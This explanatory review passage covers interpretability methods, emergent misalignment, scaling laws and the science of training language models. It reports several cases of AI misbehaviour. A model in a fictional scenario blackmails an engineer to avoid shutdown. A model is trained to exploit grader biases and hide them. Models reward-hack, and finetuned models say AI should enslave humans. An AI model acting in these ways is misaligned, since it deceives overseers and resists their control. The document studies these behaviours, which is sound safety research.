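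But changing a model's activations might cause misbehaviour that would never occur otherwise, which Nanda's team calls a core difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same size is a useful control because it shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. It can't show that the chosen direction represents only the model's recognition that it is being tested. If the prompts about testing were also more formal or more concerned with ethics, subtracting the direction would weaken those qualities too.

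The explanation of refusal is more convincing because researchers could both suppress and induce the behaviour. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This explains the last step of a refusal, but not how earlier layers recognise that a request is harmful, or why some harmful requests go undetected.

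A direction also represents only what someone thought to look for. *LatentQA* describes training a second language model to answer broader questions from the activations. But the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Anthropic's researchers built a similar system and found that rewording a question could shift the system's scores by ten percentage points. Given a prompt about bypassing electronic locks, the system produced an unfounded explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name.

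### Translating activations into sentences and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations without being given a question about them. It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the first copy should learn to include the information the second needs.

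They score the reconstruction like this:

score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A pair that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

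A description can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some pairs began to produce garbled text while their scores rose. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

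The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some results were incoherent.

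Adding anything to do with mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured a step the model used to reach its answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

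The method has also helped to explain an accidental fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in the WeirdChat catalogue. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led researchers to suspect a cause that nobody had thought to look for, namely training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They found such examples in the data, but only retraining without them would prove that they caused the fault.

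In another case, the descriptions quickly provided a hypothesis, and a circuit method supported it with a more direct test. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

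### When the description is wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims did not fall as the reconstruction score improved.

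Nobody can check directly whether the model "suspects" a test, as they could a claim about the text, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was in one. The rate of such mentions fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. Descriptions mentioned a test in only 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

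These results can be used to compare tests, but the absolute figures are not reliable. On one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and apparently missed the relevant ones.

A trial on a deliberately misaligned model raises a harder question about where the descriptions come from. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the systems that grade chatbots. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. AI agents that could read natural language descriptions found the cause even without access to the training data, which Anthropic's researchers had not reliably done with earlier tools. Some of the descriptions the agents read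 named the Oxford study.

But the model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already held information about the study. It might have added this information from its weights instead of finding it in the activations. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden motive, but it should matter to someone who wants to know whether the motive produced a particular answer, because the description could be right about the model in general and wrong about that answer.

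*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers an approach that is easier to check. A language model receives a direction and writes passages that should strongly activate it. Anyone can then run the passages through the original model and measure whether they do. The passages activated 89 percent of sparse autoencoder features that the system had not seen in training. A person still has to work out what the passages have in common.

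Natural language autoencoders are also expensive to run. They generate about 500 tokens for every token they describe, which makes it impractical to cover a whole conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens.

### Finding words the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a less flexible method with no second model that could invent things. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Take one of the numbers partway through a model's calculation and increase it slightly. Numbers in the last layer will change, which makes some words more likely and others less so. A table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and many positions in each:

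*J* = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in activations at this layer)

For an activation *h*, they then multiply *J* by *h* and apply the model's usual last step to the result, which gives every token a score. They take the list of top-scoring tokens as the reading.

Averaging matters because it removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small change raises the score for "France" by 3, 1 and 2 on three prompts. The average is 2, so the change generally makes the model more likely to mention France. If another change raises the score for "blue" by 6 on one prompt and lowers it by 3 on the other two, the average is 0, so the lens does not show that effect.

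When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the readings indicated that the model had recognised a bug in code or an attempt to manipulate it through false search results. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words including "secretly" and "trick".

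The researchers use the name J-space for the patterns that combine a few of these word directions. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. The J-space therefore looks like a coarse-graining of the model, a small set of variables that many later calculations use. It is only a partial one, because much of what the model does continues without it.

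Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, from which many separate processes can read information. The lens works the same way whether or not this comparison is right. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) discusses the comparison from the perspective of neuroscience, and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote that paper. Gurnee and colleagues list features of the brain's proposed workspace that a Transformer lacks, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

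The method's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Unless researchers extend it, it finds only concepts that match a single token, so it could easily miss "subarachnoid haemorrhage". Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy effects that distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

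In the most impressive test, Gurnee and colleagues went beyond reading a model's patterns and trained it to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses to prepare for speech, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. The model did behave better in uninterrupted tasks, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Training on ethical statements might help for many other reasons, so this improvement alone is weak support. But words such as "honest" had become more prominent in the J-space, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those patterns.

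### A test case: why narrow training can make a model broadly harmful

Emergent misalignment is a good test of these methods because the behaviour is clear, it surprised people, and many teams have tried to explain it. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without saying so. On eight questions they had selected about other topics, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6 percent. GPT-4.1, a newer model, reached about 50 percent on the selected questions.

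In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore can't be the cause. The effect seems to depend on what the code suggests about whoever wrote it.

Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the training, and found a feature that they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, which gave a warning when their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

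Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found something similar in an open model. They took a direction for misalignment from one retrained copy and removed it from other copies that had been retrained on different harmful data, such as bad medical advice. This eliminated most of the misbehaviour in those copies. A single variable therefore describes much of what several kinds of training do, and people want this kind of simplicity from an explanation.

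Sam Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a more general account at Anthropic in February 2026, the persona selection model. According to this account, a model learns to portray many characters from the text it reads. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and every training example is evidence about what this character is like. An invented calculation with two possible characters shows how this would work:

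| | Careful assistant | Malicious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 1% | 50% |
| Probability after one such example | 28% | 72% |
| Chance of writing insecure code for a class | 90% | 90% |
| Probability after one such example | 95% | 5% |

This explains why the same code has different effects. It also suggests a remedy. If the training prompt asks for bad behaviour, that behaviour should no longer count as evidence of bad character. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model on coding tasks where it learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave in other ways. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

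That is a useful success for the general idea, but it doesn't count as a new prediction of the persona selection model, because the experiment came first and Betley's security class result had already suggested the same thing. Runjin Chen and colleagues provide a stronger case. They used contrasting instructions to find directions for malice, flattery and making things up. Before training a model, they measured how far a set of training examples lay along each direction and used this to predict how the model would change.

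The persona selection model could just as easily have explained a different result. A well-meaning but careless programmer would also write insecure code, but wouldn't want to enslave anyone. If training had selected that character, the language model would have become a worse programmer and stayed polite. To make a risky prediction, the persona selection model would need to specify in advance which characters are available and how likely each one is.

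Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tended to produce general misalignment, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model and was more stable. So the characters in the text help explain what the model became, and the ease of learning general misalignment helps explain why its behaviour changed so broadly.

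### Does a successful intervention show understanding?

The best argument that explanations above the level of neurons provide understanding is that interventions can rule out alternatives. If refusal depended on hundreds of unrelated rules, removing one direction should not have eliminated most of it in 13 models. Google DeepMind researchers also argue that a proxy task can measure understanding, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from acting deceptively. People who can do this on new prompts know something about the cause, even if they can't identify the neurons involved.

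But people can often control things they don't understand. Nanda's team acknowledges that the researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had a highly incomplete picture of what was happening inside it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when teams judge methods by such results, they keep the ones that improve a score and neglect the search for understanding. It adds that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be false. That seems too harsh, since the method led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty translations. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the strategy, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would prove useful.

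Asking what each success lets someone predict makes the disagreement easier to settle. A detector that works on labelled examples shows that the information is present. Steering shows that changing the information can change behaviour, though possibly through a route the model doesn't normally use. Neither is enough to predict how the model will behave with a different prompt or after different training. The experiments on interrupted reflection and on Chen's training data are better evidence of understanding, because researchers used an explanation of the model to predict how a new kind of training would affect it.

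Knowing why an internal signal appears matters even to people who only want to detect bad behaviour reliably. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The company built linear probes that detect the signal in real time. A developer can use such a probe to stop a cheating model without knowing why the signal is there. But if the probe detects nothing in the next model, the developer won't know whether that model doesn't cheat or cheats without producing the signal.

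## Is a core explanatory science of language models attainable?

Chemists can often predict how a compound nobody has made before will react, because a few principles about atoms and electrons apply to all compounds. A core explanatory science of language models would likewise be a small body of shared principles from which people could derive and predict many behaviours of many models. A developer could then work out whether the next model is likely to cheat, instead of waiting to see whether a probe detects it.

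Four tests distinguish such a science from a collection of useful findings:

- Its principles are few compared with the behaviours they explain.
- They hold for models and designs that played no part in finding them. The imagined Newformer would be the hardest case.
- They yield predictions that someone records before the experiment.
- Engineers can use them to choose an intervention and foresee its effects.

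A discovery in the 1870s confirmed a prediction Mendeleev had made from the periodic table. He had left a gap below aluminium, and a French chemist found an element, gallium, that fitted it. The chemist measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev replied that it should be about 5.9, and a better measurement showed that he was right.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough recent case for such a science in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network. It should start from the equations of training, agree with experiments and have clear limits. They don't want it to describe everything, since a theory as detailed as the network itself would be of little use.

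### What a scaling law can predict

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error equal to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the loss added by the limited data.

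The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants they published, the formula gives:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model would have about the same loss if it always had to guess among seven equally likely tokens. This number is called the perplexity.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected constants barely change the total, but they change the reasons for it:

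| Part of Chinchilla's loss | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

According to the old figures, a shortage of data hurt Chinchilla's performance twice as much as its limited size did, but the new figures put the two effects at about equal. The difference matters to anyone deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation, because the corrected formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio the team had used, while the original formula gives several times as many.

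### When the trend changes

The formula implies diminishing returns. With *a* = 0.34, halving the part of the loss due to limited size takes nearly eight times as many weights. Yet the losses of OpenAI's models have recently been falling faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

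The formula may still hold despite the break. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

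Whichever explanation is right, nobody could have derived the date of the break from the scaling law, because the law takes the training recipe as given. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their models were small, and these ratios may differ for large ones. But the formula omits data quality, apparently the main source of progress, because *D* only counts tokens. Lucas's warning about changes of policy therefore applies to the law's constants whenever developers change the recipe.

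The law also does not predict which behaviours appear. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss before their later training, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who helped to discover scaling laws, points out that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but does not depend on this later stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

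Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That is a little unfair to people who forecast particular benchmark scores, but they have to choose the benchmark first. Even the overall trend depends on the measure chosen. Epoch AI, a research group, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

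### Why does loss fall so smoothly?

Physicists could use Kepler's laws of planetary motion long before Newton explained them. Similarly, researchers can use scaling laws but cannot yet explain them. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict the exponents *a* and *b* from the data and the design of the network.

One candidate is the quanta hypothesis, which Eric Michaud and others proposed in 2023. It holds that a network learns many separate skills in order of usefulness and acquires each one suddenly. Suppose the most useful skill would remove 1/2 of the avoidable error, the next 1/6, the next 1/12, and skill number *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). A network with nine skills would have a tenth of the error left, and one with 99 skills would have a hundredth. The separate jumps add up to a smooth curve, which would explain how an ability can appear suddenly while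 average error falls steadily.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the pattern in artificial tasks built from many small problems, and found tentative signs of it in language models. If someone could list a model's skills and how often text requires each one, they could use the hypothesis to predict the order in which abilities appear, which Yudkowsky said nobody had done. But no such list exists, and there is no agreed way to tell where one skill ends and another begins.

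Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, gives a different reason for sudden changes. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the number of weights exaggerates how complicated the network is. Watanabe replaced that number with a quantity λ. An ideal learner that has seen *n* examples prefers the solution with the lowest total of

*n* × loss + λ ln *n*

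Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.25 and λ = 100. After 10,000 examples, the totals are 3,092 and 3,421, so the learner selects the simple solution. It switches to the complicated one at around 17,600 examples, and by 30,000 the totals are 9,103 and 8,531. The ideal learner considers all possible weights, whereas real training follows a single path through them, so researchers still have to show when the prediction holds for a real network.

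### Networks simple enough to solve

Simon and colleagues put much of their hope in networks whose training people can work out exactly. In a deep linear network, every layer only multiplies and adds. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, such a network learns each pattern in its data separately. If *a* is the strength of a pattern and *s* is how much of it the network has learned, then, in suitable units of time:

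rate of change of *s* = 2*s*(*a* − *s*)

If *s* starts at 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 by time 1.04. By then, it has learned less than 1 percent of a pattern of strength 1, and it doesn't learn half of that pattern until time 3.45. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. But a deep linear network can't process language, because its output is always a weighted sum of its inputs.

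Another approach is to imagine a network with infinitely many neurons, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many molecules. In the first version that theorists solved, the network's internal features hardly changed during training, so it couldn't explain how networks learn features. Later versions allow features to change.

The theory has also produced exact numbers that hold in real networks. In ordinary training, the program repeatedly steps downhill on the error surface. In a valley of curvature *c*, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*c*. With η = 0.1 and *c* = 15, the distance halves with every step. With *c* = 25, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows by half. The distance shrinks only if *c* is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In experiments on several types of image network, the curvature rose to about 2/η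 and stayed there. These experiments used all the training data for each step, whereas developers train language models on small random batches.

Engineers already use a related result. If they adjust the training settings correctly as a network gets wider, a step size that works well on a small model also works well on a large one. The result passes all four tests as a theory of how to train a network, but it does not predict what the network will do after training.

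### Later training as natural selection

Theories of reinforcement learning get closer to behaviour. Suppose some of a model's answers flatter the user and the others don't. If flattering answers get higher scores, training makes flattery more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation inspired by population genetics. Its simplest form is:

rate of change of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k* × *g*

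Here *p* is the share of answers that show the behaviour, *g* is how far their scores exceed those of other answers, in standard deviations, and *k* depends on the training method. With an invented value of 0.02 per step for *k* × *g*, a behaviour spreads like this:

| Training steps | Starts in 1% of answers | Starts in 0.01% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 97% | 23% |

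A behaviour's starting frequency therefore matters as well as its reward. Training can't reward a behaviour that never occurs in the graded answers. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to illustrate these "rich-get-richer" effects and studies how earlier training shapes what reinforcement learning later amplifies.

The Beam researchers estimated the constant from one training run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62 percent of the variation. They also used the same constant, with measurements made before reinforcement learning, to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. Few other results on language models both predict what will happen and help people decide what to change.

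Other researchers have found similar regularities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations of the same type for competing problem-solving strategies. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 8 models and 7 training methods, a single direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. The weights moved along that direction at a steady rate, so early training was enough to predict later training.

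Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has made such predictions its priority. It explained in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If a model practises one task 1,000 times, a trick for that task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If it practises 100 tasks ten times each, a trick for one task has only ten chances, while a general strategy still has 1,000.

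Such findings may not transfer to other models. Apollo and OpenAI had found that later versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader. vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result. But a good theory would have predicted which model would show the effect.

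These equations also have to start from a list of behaviours. Similarly, a population geneticist can predict how fast a mutation will spread but not which mutation will occur.

### Predicting how training generalises

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a useful test of how well researchers can predict what a model will learn from new training data. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. On their account, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction, when it was in an unfamiliar situation where it could act on its own. Consistent with this account, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

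The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for refusing | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
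| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of advice to users worked as well as training on refusals with reasons, even though the advice was less like the test and used 28 times less text. It also did best on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it.

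Based on this idea, the researchers expected documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, to help too. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The prediction was correct, but it covered only the direction of the change, not the size. Anthropic has used the methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Still, several results surprised the researchers, and they don't fully understand why documents taught the constitution better than conversations did. They say such gaps limit their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

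| Candidate | Few principles? | Holds for new models? | Predicts in advance? | Guides intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | One formula | The form does, but the constants change | Average error, not behaviours | How to divide computation between size and data |
| Quanta and singular learning theory | Yes | Largely untested on large models | Sudden changes, but rarely which ones | Not yet |
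| Theories of training settings | Yes | For several designs | How training will proceed | Which settings to use |
| Selection equations | Yes | Mixed evidence | Whether a known behaviour will spread | Which rewards to change |
| Teaching reasons | One rule of thumb | For several Claude models | The direction of a change | What to include in the training data |

### Physics or biology?

The candidate theories with the most precise laws explain the least about behaviour. Some people therefore expect the field to resemble biology, with many local models and no common core. Biologists learn how kidneys work by studying kidneys, not by deriving the answer from a general law. Research on language models has often produced similarly local findings. For example, small changes in a network's design or starting weights can change the method it uses for modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock),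 and different attention heads matter for different kinds of in-context learning.

Simon and colleagues accept more of this view than their title suggests. In their division of the field, learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. They place learning mechanics, their own theory, furthest from psychology, and say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They also expect it to take a long time to reach large language models. So even if they are right that there will be a theory of deep learning, it may not explain why a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

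Sceptics add that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop, and that there is far more to measure in today's networks. This is a fair reply to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it doesn't show that one is near.

Biology also has a core in evolutionary theory. Simon and colleagues recall the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Natural selection explains why animals have organs that suit their way of life, and population genetics makes it mathematical, but biologists still have to study the kidney to learn how it works. A science of language models could plausibly be similar. A few principles of training would explain why certain kinds of mechanism and behaviour arise, and researchers would have to study each model to find the details. Such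 a science would pass the first two tests more easily than the others, because predictions about a particular model would also require measurements of that model.

### Do similar representations point to shared laws?

The best evidence for common principles is that different networks often represent the world in similar ways. Simon and colleagues cite studies in which the internal representations of language models became more like those of vision models as the language models improved. In another study, image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many systems share a behaviour, its cause should lie in what the systems have in common, which should be simpler to describe than any one system.

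How similar two networks seem depends on the measure. Similarly, two maps could both put Paris next to Lyon and Tokyo next to Osaka but show different distances between Europe and Japan. The maps would be identical on a measure based only on each city's nearest neighbours, but not on one that compares all the distances. Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work showing that the apparent convergence between networks depends crucially on the choice of measure.

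The similarity between language models could also come from their data. Most learn from much the same text, so they could resemble one another even if different laws governed their training. Some similarities remain when researchers change the dataset, which is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Even if the similarity does come from the data, an explanation based on the structure of human text would be valuable, and Simon and colleagues include a theory of data in their programme.

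The greater difficulty in explaining behaviour is that people often ask how models differ. An earlier comparison found that models' representations were much less alike after the point where each model's answer was settled than before it. A shared law might explain why all models represent headaches similarly, but not why advice to lie down in a dark room appears in only one model's response to a patient.

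### Will AI systems find the theory?

AI systems now do some of this research, and they do best when a computer can score the result. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working autonomously, had trained small models to score better on benchmarks that test for faults such as deception and flattery. Its best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Computers could also score much of the work towards a core science, for example by checking whether a formula predicts the loss of a new model, or whether a description of a neuron predicts when it will be active.

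Judgements about which explanations are worth having are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither task involved explanations of neural networks, so this evidence is indirect. But someone has to decide which behaviours a theory should cover and whether two explanations really differ, which requires similar judgement.

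In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected experts to remain involved. Six months later, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their forecast now looks less likely to hold for the parts of the theory that people can state as theorems, though it still seems reasonable where nobody has agreed on what to prove. AI systems might also find theories of the kind Linehan expects, which are too large for a person to read.

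Faster research could make a core science of language models either easier or harder to reach. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. Researchers could use each new algorithm to test whether existing principles transfer, but findings that apply only to older models would go out of date sooner.
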